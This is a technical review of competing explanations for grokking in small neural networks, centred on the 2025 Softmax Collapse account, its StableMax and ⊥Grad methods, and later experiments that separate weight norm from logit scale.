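# The numerical-stability account of grokking by Tolga Birdal and colleagues, compared with earlier explanations

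## Grokking and the explanations given for it, 2022 to 2024

In grokking, a neural network reaches about 100% accuracy on its training data while still failing on test data, and its test accuracy rises only later, often after many times more training. A group at OpenAI reported the effect in 2022. Researchers commonly stop training once test performance stops improving, so they can miss it. Because grokking appears in tiny networks that can be trained on a single processor, it became a popular way to study why networks generalize.

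Most explanations from the next two years were based on the size of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In 2025, Tolga Birdal's group at Imperial College London offered a different kind of explanation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues). They argue that runaway outputs and the rounding errors they cause delay generalization and often prevent it.

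### Addition modulo 113

Much of this research uses one small task, which is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113², or 12,769, such pairs. In their main experiments, Prieto and colleagues train on 40% of them, about 5,100, and test on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. A lookup table of the training pairs would score 100% on those pairs but would be no better than guessing on the test pairs, where a random guess is right on average once in 113 tries.

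For each pair the network outputs 113 raw scores, one per possible answer. These are the logits, z₀ to z₁₁₂. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The cross-entropy loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, and training lowers the average loss over the training pairs in small gradient steps. If the correct logit is 10 and the other 112 are 0, the correct answer has a probability of 99.5% and the loss is about 0.005. Doubling every logit leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the loss to about 0.0000002. No finite logits make the loss exactly zero, so a network that already gets every training pair right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits.

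Mean-squared error (MSE) loss lacks this property. MSE is the average squared difference between the outputs and fixed targets, here 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so it reaches zero when the outputs equal the targets.

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the weights. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, with a strength usually written λ. It is the most common form of regularization, a term for techniques that discourage a network from merely fitting its training set.

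### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to fill in missing entries in binary operation tables: modular addition and division, polynomials, and the composition of permutations. In their best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of all pairs. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. In between, the test loss rose for a long time before it fell again.

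That run used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, without weight decay. Power and colleagues chose this setting to show how late generalization can begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay, and most later explanations depend on it.

They also found that the delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On the composition of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table available for training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%, while the time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. The long gap appeared only near the smallest training sets from which the network could still generalize.

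Of the training methods Power and colleagues compared, weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples needed relative to most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights toward their starting values also helped, but less than pulling them toward zero. Adding random noise to the updates helped too. They cautiously concluded that weight decay works partly because small weights suit these tasks. They did not propose a mechanism for the delay.

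### A zone of moderate weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed an explanation based on the norm of the weights. For each value of the norm, they found the weight direction with the lowest training loss and recorded the training and test loss there. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high when the norm is too small and then flat and near zero for every larger norm. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a moderate norm w_c.

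A network that starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c soon finds a point where the training loss is almost zero. The gradient there is almost zero as well, so only weight decay still moves the weights, and it shrinks the norm roughly as w₀·exp(−λt). The network reaches the zone of good generalization after a time

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / λ

Liu and colleagues tested whether halving the weight decay doubles the time a network takes to generalize, using a toy problem where one network learned to imitate another from 100 examples. With starting weights at twice their usual size, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay, and the time to fit the training data did not depend on it. At half the usual size, the network generalized quickly whatever the weight decay.

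The same method produced grokking on ordinary data. For handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000, multiplied the initial weights by a constant above 1, and trained with MSE loss and weight decay. The network fitted the training images early, and test accuracy rose much later. Grokking was weaker on film reviews, where the initial weights were six times their normal size. They argued that algorithmic tasks don't need larger initial weights because a network without a good internal representation of the numbers has to classify on the order of p² separate cases, while a network with one has to classify only about p. A starting norm that suits a network without a good representation is therefore too large for a network that has one.

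This account correctly predicts the timescale of grokking in the toy problem. Holding a network at a small fixed norm also almost eliminated grokking, which is good evidence because it is a direct intervention. The account is weakest when there is no weight decay (λ = 0). A network that starts outside the zone should then never generalize, yet the one in the division run of Power and colleagues did. So did a network in one of the new examples, which predicted a property of molecules. Its starting weights were three times the normal size, and its test loss dropped late and sharply. Liu and colleagues inferred that some implicit regularization must be at work there, but did not identify it.

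### Two solutions inside one network

A curve of loss against weight norm doesn't show what the network is computing while its test accuracy is flat. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) answered that question for a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 by working out its algorithm from its weights. They trained it on 30% of the possible input pairs, with cross-entropy loss and weight decay.

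The trained network adds by rotating around a circle. It represents the input a by the cosine and sine of w·a, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and does the same for b. Trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of w(a + b), and the logit for each candidate answer c contains the term cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. When w is 14 times 2π/113, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 against a maximum of 1, though the same answer scores −0.990 when w is 35 times 2π/113. The network in the main run added up the terms for five frequencies, and only the correct answer scored high on all of them. When Nanda and colleagues deleted every other component from the logits, the test loss fell by 70%, which is strong evidence that they had found the algorithm the network uses.

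Knowing the five frequencies, they could follow the algorithm before it showed in the test accuracy. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits; it falls as the general algorithm takes shape. "Excluded loss" is the training loss with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers. The two measures divide the main run into three phases (one epoch is one pass through the training data):

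| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; the key frequencies play no part yet |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall; training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly; the weight norm falls sharply |

The jump in test accuracy thus comes at the end of a gradual process. By then the network has largely learned the general algorithm, and accuracy jumps because training removes the memorized answers that had been overriding the algorithm.

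Nanda and colleagues attributed both of the later phases to weight decay, since the sum of squared weights falls in each. Removing weight decay gave stronger evidence than this timing. The network then never grokked, and the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Weaker decay delayed grokking. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay in some settings, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Some form of regularization therefore seemed necessary, though not weight decay in particular. The amount of data also mattered, as before. With weight decay on and at least 60% of the pairs in the training set, the network generalized at once.

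*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a quantitative account of why weight decay should remove the memorized answers and leave the general algorithm. The paper uses "circuit" for an internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits, and calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. Cross-entropy loss pushes logits up while weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance. If a memorizing and a generalizing circuit both fit the training data, shifting weight norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one lowers the total loss. Grokking follows when the generalizing circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, the delay disappeared when both developed at the same speed, and generalization never occurred when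 the generalizing circuit was less efficient.

According to the theory, the norm a memorizing circuit needs for a given logit grows with the dataset, because the circuit has to store each new training example. A generalizing circuit already handles new examples, so it needs no more norm than before. Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels to measure pure memorization, and found that the norm rose with dataset size at fixed logits. In generalizing networks, it stayed flat. The critical dataset size is the point at which both circuits need the same norm for a given logit, and below it the memorizing circuit needs less.

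From this, Varma and colleagues predicted a previously unreported effect, which they called "ungrokking." If a network that has already grokked is trained further on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient solution, so test accuracy should collapse even though the network has seen no new or contradictory data. In their experiments, test accuracy did fall sharply once the subset shrank past a threshold. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay, λ, as expected under the theory, because λ sets how hard the weights shrink and does not affect which circuit is more efficient. They also looked for networks stuck between the two solutions near the critical size, and at least 6 of 200 runs, on 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, ended at middling test accuracy.

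Confirmed predictions of this kind are stronger support than a fit to known curves, and the efficiency account is the best tested of these explanations for training with weight decay. It does not explain why the generalizing circuit develops more slowly. It also relies on weight decay for the reallocation, but grokking can occur without weight decay. Varma and colleagues wrote of those cases, "This demonstrates that our explanation is incomplete." They suspected that gradient descent has some built-in bias that acts in the same direction as weight decay.

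### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, started from a case that the weight-norm accounts cannot explain. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 90% of the pairs for addition modulo 23, using MSE loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weight norm rose throughout training.

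Their explanation rests on a distinction from the theory of wide networks. In lazy training the weights move so little that the network's output is almost a linear function of them:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, a network can fit its training data only by recombining the features it had at the start, which are essentially random. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. On this view, grokking happens when a network first fits the data lazily, with features that do not generalize, and changes its features later.

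A factor α that multiplies a network's output controls how much its features change during training. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data and the features barely change, which is called lazy training. When α is small, the weights have to move further and the features change early. Larger initial weights have a similar effect to a larger α, and Kumar and colleagues took this to be the real reason why such weights had produced grokking in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. They worked the idea out in a small regression problem with a purely quadratic target and a network whose initial features were mostly linear. Early in training, the network relied mainly on linear functions of the input and its test error rose; later the weights aligned with the target and the error fell. Raising α lengthened the delay before this fall, and lowering α removed it.

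Tuning α also made grokking appear or vanish on the handwritten digits and on the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which was trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. However, the transformer departed from its linear approximation early in training and still grokked, so Kumar and colleagues concluded that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning.

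Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion by proof in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They first pointed out a problem with the idea of a special zone of weight norm. In many common networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c multiplies every output by a fixed power of c. This doesn't change the predictions, so the same classifiers are available at every norm. The norm must therefore affect the course of training.

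Their theorems cover smooth networks with this scaling property, initial weights enlarged by a large factor s, and a small but nonzero weight decay λ. Until just before time (ln s)/λ, the weights shrink while their direction stays almost fixed. The norm is still large enough that a tiny change in direction fits all the training data, so the network stays in the lazy regime. Just after that time, the norm is too small for this, so the direction has to change, and the network moves toward a solution that separates the classes by a wide margin relative to its weight norm. The formula for the switching time has the same form as the estimate by Liu and colleagues, but it comes with a proof that the switch is sharp and a different explanation of why it happens.

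Whether the late solution is the better one depends on the task, so grokking does not show that longer training always improves generalization. Lyu and colleagues built a classification problem where the lazy solution generalizes and the late one does not. The network reached 100% test accuracy, held it for a while, and then fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. They named this "misgrokking".

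### Cross-entropy without weight decay

By the end of 2023, there were tested explanations for grokking with weight decay, and a good explanation for grokking without it in shallow networks trained with MSE loss. None of these explained grokking well with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, the setting in which it was originally discovered.

There was some theoretical reason to expect grokking without weight decay (λ = 0), because gradient descent on cross-entropy loss still slowly pushes many networks toward wide-margin solutions. Lyu and colleagues tested this on modular addition, raising the learning rate as the loss fell because a constant rate made progress far too slow. The network reached perfect test accuracy, but the rise stretched from about 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ units of training time. This result therefore doesn't explain why test accuracy would jump sharply, or why the jump would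 come within a million steps.

The experimental results also conflicted. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they trained on 30% of the pairs without regularization. Power and colleagues had seen it on division with 50% of the pairs, and had found some generalization on permutations without weight decay when the training share was high. The networks differed in depth, and Nanda and colleagues suspected that slingshots, recurring spikes in the loss late in training with optimizers such as Adam, play the role of weight decay in such runs. That leaves the role of dataset size unexplained. A critical dataset size determines which solution weight decay will favour, so it does not apply when there is no weight decay. Laziness can delay generalization, but it does not explain why a modest cut in the training set turns a delay into what looks like permanent failure under one loss function,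 or why weight decay is so often needed to end the lazy phase. Prieto and colleagues studied this boundary between training sets that were large enough and those that were not, and looked for the cause in the arithmetic of the softmax.

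## The January 2025 paper: rounding errors and growing logits

Lucas Prieto is the first author of the Imperial College London paper, and Pedro Mediano and Tolga Birdal are joint senior authors. Prieto and colleagues presented it as a poster at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

Birdal and colleagues claim that a rounding error, which they call Softmax Collapse, stops grokking by ending learning before the network has generalized. They also claim that grokking is delayed by "naïve loss minimization", their name for lowering the loss by scaling up the logits. Logits that keep growing eventually cause Softmax Collapse.

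### A loss of exactly zero

The number format float32 has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number it can store above 1 is about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The computer rounds each result to the nearest available number. Adding a positive number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 therefore gives 1, which is called an absorption error. Float32 can store far smaller numbers, down to about 10⁻³⁸, so the small number is lost only when it is added to 1.

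The softmax contains an addition of this kind. To avoid overflow, standard software subtracts the largest logit from all the logits before exponentiating, which turns the largest term into exp(0) = 1. When the correct class y has the largest logit, the cross-entropy loss is

L = log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k − z_y))

Addition modulo 113 has 112 wrong answers for each problem. If they all have a logit of 0 and the correct logit is 20, the small terms add up to 112 × exp(−20), and the loss is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. The loss computed in float32 is within a few percent of this. At a correct logit of 22, the small terms total only 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, so the full sum rounds to 1 and the computed loss is exactly 0.

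The outcome depends on the logit margin, which is how far the correct logit exceeds the log of the summed exponentials of the others. In this example, the margin is the correct logit minus ln 112, or 15.3 in the first case and 17.3 in the second. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put the cutoff at 16.6 for float32 and 36.7 for float64, which has 53 significant bits.

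A loss of zero is harmful because the correct class's gradient also becomes zero. The gradient for each logit is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. At a correct logit of 22, the correct class's gradient should be −3.1 × 10⁻⁸, but the computer gets 1 − 1 = 0, so training no longer raises the correct logit. The wrong classes keep their tiny gradients, about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ each. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also describes this behaviour in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

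Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even a gradient of 10⁻⁸ can produce a step of useful size, but a gradient of exactly zero cannot.

### Test accuracy stops when collapse begins

Prieto and colleagues tested the first claim by changing the precision of the softmax. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, using the AdamW optimizer with weight decay set to zero. The training set held 40%, 60% or 70% of all pairs, and the softmax ran in float16, float32 or float64. At every epoch they measured the share of training examples in collapse.

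With the larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise without any regularization, then stopped when collapse set in. Collapse came later at higher precision and sooner in float16, and the later it came, the higher test accuracy climbed. With 40% of the pairs, the network collapsed before test accuracy began to rise, even in float64, so that run looks like ordinary memorization.

This suggests why a modest cut in the training set can turn slow generalization into none. A smaller set is easier to memorize, so the logits become extreme sooner, leaving less time for a general solution to form. It also suggests why float64 was not enough for the 40% run to generalize. Float64 is about 500 million times finer than float32, but because of the exponential, the permitted margin only slightly more than doubles, from 16.6 to 36.7.

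Varying the precision is a good test because it leaves the data, the network and the mathematical loss unchanged. For the larger training sets, the result is strong evidence that rounding stops learning. The evidence is weaker for the 40% training set, because the network did not generalize at any precision tested.

The effect does not depend on Adam. Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of stepping down the gradient. They divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient so that steps would not shrink as the loss fell. Collapse again stopped generalization.

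They also imitated the collapse in a network that was on its way to generalizing in float64, by removing the correct class's gradient from epoch 6,000 onward. Test accuracy stopped improving, much as it had in the collapsed runs. However, they removed the gradient by multiplying the correct logit by zero at each step, which also changes the softmax sum and therefore the gradients of the wrong classes. The run supports the view that losing the correct-class gradient is enough to stop learning, but it does not isolate that cause.

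### StableMax

If rounding in the softmax stops grokking, a loss that avoids the rounding should restore it. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function s that grows linearly for positive logits and approaches zero slowly for negative ones:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0

s(x) = 1 / (1 − x) if x < 0

StableMax(z_c) = s(z_c) / Σ_k s(z_k)

In the example with a correct logit of 22, s(22) is 23 and each of the 112 wrong answers contributes s(0) = 1. The correct answer gets a probability of 23/135, or 17%. The loss is about 1.77, and the gradient for the correct logit is about −0.036, over a million times the exact softmax gradient. If the wrong logits stayed at 0, the correct one would have to exceed roughly 1.9 billion before float32 rounding dropped the other terms from the sum.

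With StableMax, the network grokked without weight decay when trained on 40% of the pairs, a setting in which it had done no better than guessing with the ordinary softmax. It grokked on both addition and multiplication modulo 113, in runs of up to 80,000 epochs, while its weight norm grew substantially. It also grokked on sparse parity, a task in which the network sees 40 binary digits and has to work out whether three particular digits contain an odd or even number of ones.

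Other ways of restraining the softmax had mixed results:

- Replacing the exponential with the quadratic 1 + x + x²/2 produced grokking within about 4,000 epochs. The implementation also held the logits down as a side effect, which probably helps to explain the speed.
- Adding the size of the logits to the loss as a penalty produced grokking on a similar timescale.
- Dividing all logits by 100,000 only postponed the collapse.
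- Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct answer slightly below 100%, prevented the collapse, but the network never fully generalized.

StableMax tests the rounding claim less cleanly than changing the precision does, because it is a different loss function, with large gradients where even an exact softmax would have tiny ones. A network might therefore grok with StableMax for reasons unrelated to rounding. The runs do show that grokking on these tasks needs neither weight decay nor any other explicit regularization. In later tests by Barron and colleagues, StableMax was less accurate than a softmax with only the rounding corrected.

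### Why the logits keep growing

A network can classify every training pair correctly with modest logits, so the collapse needs a further cause. Prieto and colleagues find it in the direction of the gradient. They define a direction of naïve loss minimization as a change d to the weights θ that lowers the training loss while multiplying every logit by the same factor c > 1 for every input x, which changes no prediction:

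f(θ + d; x) = c · f(θ; x)

For many networks this direction is easy to find, thanks to the scaling property that Lyu and colleagues had also used. A ReLU unit, the standard component in these networks, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its input doubles, its output doubles. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added at each layer), multiplying all the weights by c therefore multiplies the first layer's output by c, the second layer's by c², and so on. With L layers of weights,

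f(cθ; x) = c^L · f(θ; x)

Networks with this property are called homogeneous. A small step along the weights themselves, d = αθ with α > 0, changes the weights to (1 + α)θ and multiplies the logits by (1 + α)^L. Once the network gets every training pair right, this step lowers the loss, because z_k − z_y is negative for every wrong class k and scaling makes it more negative.

A small increase in the weights can be enough to make the computed loss zero. A network with two hidden layers has three layers of weights, so without biases, increasing all the weights by 2.3% raises the logits by about 7%. In the earlier example, this would raise the correct logit from 20 to 21.4, just past the point where the loss rounds to zero in float32.

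To test whether training moves the weights this way, Prieto and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the weights and the direction in which the gradient pushes them. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions almost always have a similarity close to 0. Soon after the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the similarity rose sharply, to as much as 0.9 in the output layers. Networks with bias terms behaved much like those without. In a one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in the matrices that encode the input symbols and produce the logits.

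At an alignment of 0.9, the part of the update at right angles to the weights is still 44% as long as the whole update, so some of each step can change what the network computes. But scaling up the logits reduces the loss, and the gradient shrinks with it, including the useful part. With plain gradient descent, each step then becomes smaller. Growing logits could plausibly slow generalization this way even before rounding errors occur.

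### A task that is harder to memorize

On this account, grokking tasks have long delays because they are so easy to memorize, which lets the scaling start early. The usual encoding gives each number its own input unit, so a pair of numbers takes up 226 inputs, two of which are switched on. Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a distinct random string of 14 binary digits. The strings carry no information about the order of the numbers, but they leave the network far fewer inputs for telling the pairs apart.

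With this encoding, training and test accuracy rose together without regularization. The long plateau in test accuracy therefore depends on how the network receives the numbers and is not inherent in modular addition. Ease of memorization may not be the whole reason, because the shorter encoding also makes different numbers share input units, which may change what the network learns first.

### ⊥Grad

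The most direct test of the second claim is to remove the scaling from each training step. Prieto and colleagues do this with ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad"), which subtracts the part of the gradient that points along the current weights and uses only what is left:

∇⊥L(θ) = ∇L(θ) − (θᵀ∇L(θ) / θᵀθ) · θ

θ_new = θ − η · ∇⊥L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate. For a network with just two weights, θ = (3, 4), and a gradient of (−1, −2), ordinary gradient descent would move the weights in the direction (1, 2), which is mostly outward. The fraction in the formula is −11/25 = −0.44, so the remaining gradient is (0.32, −0.24). This is perpendicular to (3, 4), so a small step against it changes the direction of the weight vector but leaves its length almost the same.

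The remaining step still lowers the loss if it is small enough. The slope of the loss in the direction −∇⊥L is minus the squared length of ∇⊥L, which is negative unless that vector is zero. Training with ⊥Grad therefore stops only where the full gradient is zero or parallel to the weight vector.

The SGD version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations on addition modulo 113, without weight decay or an initial phase of overfitting. The AdamW version also generalized without first overfitting, including in a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113. Without ⊥Grad or weight decay, test accuracy in these settings usually does not improve at all.

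Prieto and colleagues also compared ⊥Grad with weight decay at strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Stronger decay shortened the delay up to a point, but at 8 the network no longer generalized fully. Even the best strength, 6, was slower than ⊥Grad, which has no such setting to tune. The network with weight decay fitted its training data before it generalized, whereas training and test accuracy reached 100% almost together with ⊥Grad.

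This is good evidence that growth along the weights causes the delay in these small networks, since removing that growth removes the delay. It doesn't separate the two claims by itself, because keeping the logits moderate also prevents the collapse. The StableMax runs help separate them, because those networks avoid the collapse while their logits can still grow, and they still generalize late.

### Limits and ordinary tasks

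Preventing Softmax Collapse was not enough to produce grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. As the gradient shrinks, a second absorption error appears in the weights. A float32 weight of 0.1, for example, does not change if the update is smaller than about 4 × 10⁻⁹. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network with SGD on 30% of the pairs, the share of updates lost this way rose substantially. Adam largely avoids the problem by rescaling its steps. However, Adam adds a small constant, ε, when it divides by the size of recent gradients, and this constant can be too large for the tiny gradients late in training and stop learning before Softmax Collapse occurs.

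Networks using a simple reimplementation of PyTorch's log-softmax function kept learning after the loss had reached exactly zero, which fits the account less well. They also did better on grokking tasks than networks using the official version, though they too eventually stopped learning. Prieto and colleagues attributed the continued learning to a quirk in how PyTorch calculates gradients, so a computed loss of zero does not always mean that learning has ended.

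The theory of naïve loss minimization covers only homogeneous networks. Bias terms and skip connections (links that carry a signal past a layer) break the scaling rule for the network as a whole, though scaling the final layer alone still scales the logits in all the models Birdal and colleagues tested. For other networks, they rely on the alignment they measured and have no general proof. They also do not explain why test accuracy rises so suddenly under weight decay, but suggest that changes in the effective learning rate may be part of the reason.

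Prieto and colleagues designed StableMax and ⊥Grad to test their explanation, but they also tried both on ordinary tasks. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on three image collections, and GPT2-Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. The table gives accuracy in percent. For text, a prediction counts as correct if the right token (a word or piece of a word) is among the five the model ranks as most likely.

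| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 (top five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.17 | 59.98 | 69.33 | 60.48 |
| StableMax | 87.01 | 60.63 | 65.87 | 51.85 |
| ⊥Grad | 87.22 | 62.69 | 68.95 | 59.64 |

⊥Grad gained 2.7 points on CIFAR-100, well beyond the variation between runs, but made little difference on CIFAR-10 and was slightly worse on ImageNet and the text task. StableMax lost 3.5 points on ImageNet and almost 9 on the text task. Neither method improves performance in general, and their success on small arithmetic tasks is a poor guide to how they perform elsewhere.

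## Agreements and conflicts with the earlier explanations

### A rising weight norm

The most direct conflict is over the weight norm. Liu and colleagues had argued that a network generalizes once its norm reaches a moderate range, usually because weight decay shrinks it. The StableMax networks of Prieto and colleagues grokked while their norm rose, so grokking does not require a falling norm. Kumar and colleagues had already seen this rise in a shallow network with MSE loss, while the StableMax networks had two hidden layers and a loss based on class probabilities. These results do not rule out a favourable range, because a network could also enter it from below, and Prieto and colleagues did not measure where it would lie under StableMax.

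They also revisited grokking on handwritten digits, using 200 training images, cross-entropy loss and initial weights 100 times normal size. In a network with three layers of weights and no biases, that factor multiplies the logits by a million. Almost all training examples were close to collapse from the start. Without weight decay, the share of examples in collapse reached 100% and test accuracy stopped improving. With weight decay, the weight norm fell, the share dropped below 100%, and test accuracy rose again.

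This experiment shows that collapse occurs in a setting that researchers had explained by the norm alone. It doesn't decide between the two explanations, because both predict that accuracy improves after the norm falls. (In places, the paper credits the idea of a norm zone to *Grokking as Simplification*, a different paper by Liu's group. The idea comes from *Omnigrok*.)

### Weight decay as a brake

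Weight decay shrinks the weights along the same direction in which logit growth enlarges them. Prieto and colleagues therefore see it mainly as a way to limit that growth, which also prevents softmax collapse.

The brake acts late because the gain from scaling is large at first. With SGD, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm. At a logit margin m, the cross-entropy loss is about e^(−m). If a network with L layers of weights increases all of them by a small fraction ε, the margin grows by roughly εLm. The loss then falls by about εLm·e^(−m), while the penalty rises by ελ‖θ‖². Scaling up keeps paying off until

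L · m · e^(−m) ≈ λ‖θ‖²

With three layers, the two sides balance at a margin of about 5 when λ‖θ‖² = 0.1 and about 10 when λ‖θ‖² = 0.001. The balance point exceeds the float32 cutoff of 16.6 only if λ‖θ‖² is below about 0.000003. This rough estimate suggests why even weak weight decay can prevent collapse, and why weaker decay allows more growth before the two sides balance.

The measured losses followed this pattern, with cross-entropy falling first while the penalty rose, and both falling together later. Once scaling the weights no longer lowers the total loss, only updates that change their direction still help. Prieto and colleagues also plotted the path of the weights. SGD with weight decay started along the same path as SGD without it, lowering the training loss and raising the test loss, and then turned. The SGD version of ⊥Grad went straight toward low values of both losses, although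 SGD with weight decay eventually reached a lower loss.

This reading also fits the finding in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) that networks learning addition modulo 97 grokked only within a narrow range of weight decay strengths. Too little decay lets the logits grow, and too much can stop a network from fitting its training data.

The brake and the norm zone thus involve the same effect on the weights. The two explanations differ on whether the norm delays generalization directly or through the logits. One advantage of the norm account is that it includes a formula for the delay, which Prieto and colleagues do not derive.

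### Separating the norm from the logits

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* that the weight norm determines how long grokking takes. When they trained networks freely on addition modulo 59, with weight decay, the networks grokked at a norm of about 55 whether the training set held 30% or 65% of the pairs. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The networks grokked at every value from 46 to 71, but the median time to grok rose from about 1,500 steps to about 28,000 over that range. A norm of 55 is therefore the value that free training happens to reach by the time the network generalizes, not a threshold for grokking.

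Rescaling the weights also rescales the logits, so this experiment can't show which of the two matters. In a second study, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, the same lead author (Truong, 2026) separated them by holding the norm fixed and dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, before computing the loss. A higher temperature means smaller logits at the same norm. The table shows median results over 12 runs for addition modulo 59 with cross-entropy loss. "Logit scale" is the average length of the logit vector after the division, measured when the network groks.

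| Norm, relative to baseline | Temperature | Logit scale | Steps to grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm by 15% more than tripled the time to grok, from 3,675 to 12,600 steps, and a higher temperature undid most of this increase. By interpolation in the table, a network with the higher norm but the baseline logit scale would grok after about 5,170 steps. The temperature would then remove (12,600 − 5,170) / (12,600 − 3,675) = 83% of the added delay. For addition modulo 97, the figure was 89%. The time to fit the training data hardly changed, so the temperature did not simply speed up all learning.

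This route was absent under MSE loss, where the targets fix the size of the outputs, so changing the temperature barely moved the logit scale. A 15% higher norm still lengthened the time to grok by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, but through a mechanism that Truong did not identify.

For cross-entropy, this experiment is the best evidence that the norm acts mostly through the logits, because it changes one while holding the other fixed. The exact fractions come from small networks on two versions of one task. A transformer without layer normalization (a component that rescales a network's internal signals) behaved similarly, but its logits were too erratic for a comparable estimate.

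The result supports the 2025 paper's focus on logits but changes part of its explanation. Holding the norm fixed removes growth along the weights at every step and cancels weight decay almost completely, because both only rescale the weights. The networks still generalized late, so large logits seem to delay generalization even when the norm is not growing. The delay also occurred without rounding errors, since no training example was in collapse at the 15% higher norm.

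In a float64 check, the float32 and float64 networks grokked at nearly the same time when the norm was 15% above baseline. At 25% above baseline, the float32 network grokked after about 25,000 steps, with 31% of its training examples in collapse, while the float64 network had not grokked by 60,000 steps. Collapse seems to have hastened grokking here, whereas Prieto and colleagues found that it stops grokking. Truong treated the float32 result as an artifact and left it out of the fitted curve. The comparison covers only one task at one extreme norm, so it is weak evidence against the general claim, but it shows that zero gradients for some examples do not always end learning.

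The norm also affects how much each step changes the network. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argued that the effective learning rate, the step size relative to the norm, drives grokking. They trained a transformer on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117. It generalized quickly and consistently when they periodically rescaled the weights to keep the norm roughly constant. When they let the norm change freely, the transformer needed strong weight decay to do the same.

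However, the effective learning rate cannot explain the long delays in the fixed-norm runs of Truong and colleagues. Raising the norm from 46 to 71 reduced the relative step size by about a third but made grokking 19 times slower. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grokking by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

### Where the norm account holds

The norm account has gained stronger support since 2025 for training with MSE loss and weight decay. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrated the idea with a two-weight model, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the example perfectly. Training that starts from (−1, 1) quickly reaches about (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of perfect solutions to the one with the smallest norm, about (1,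 1), which adds any two numbers correctly.

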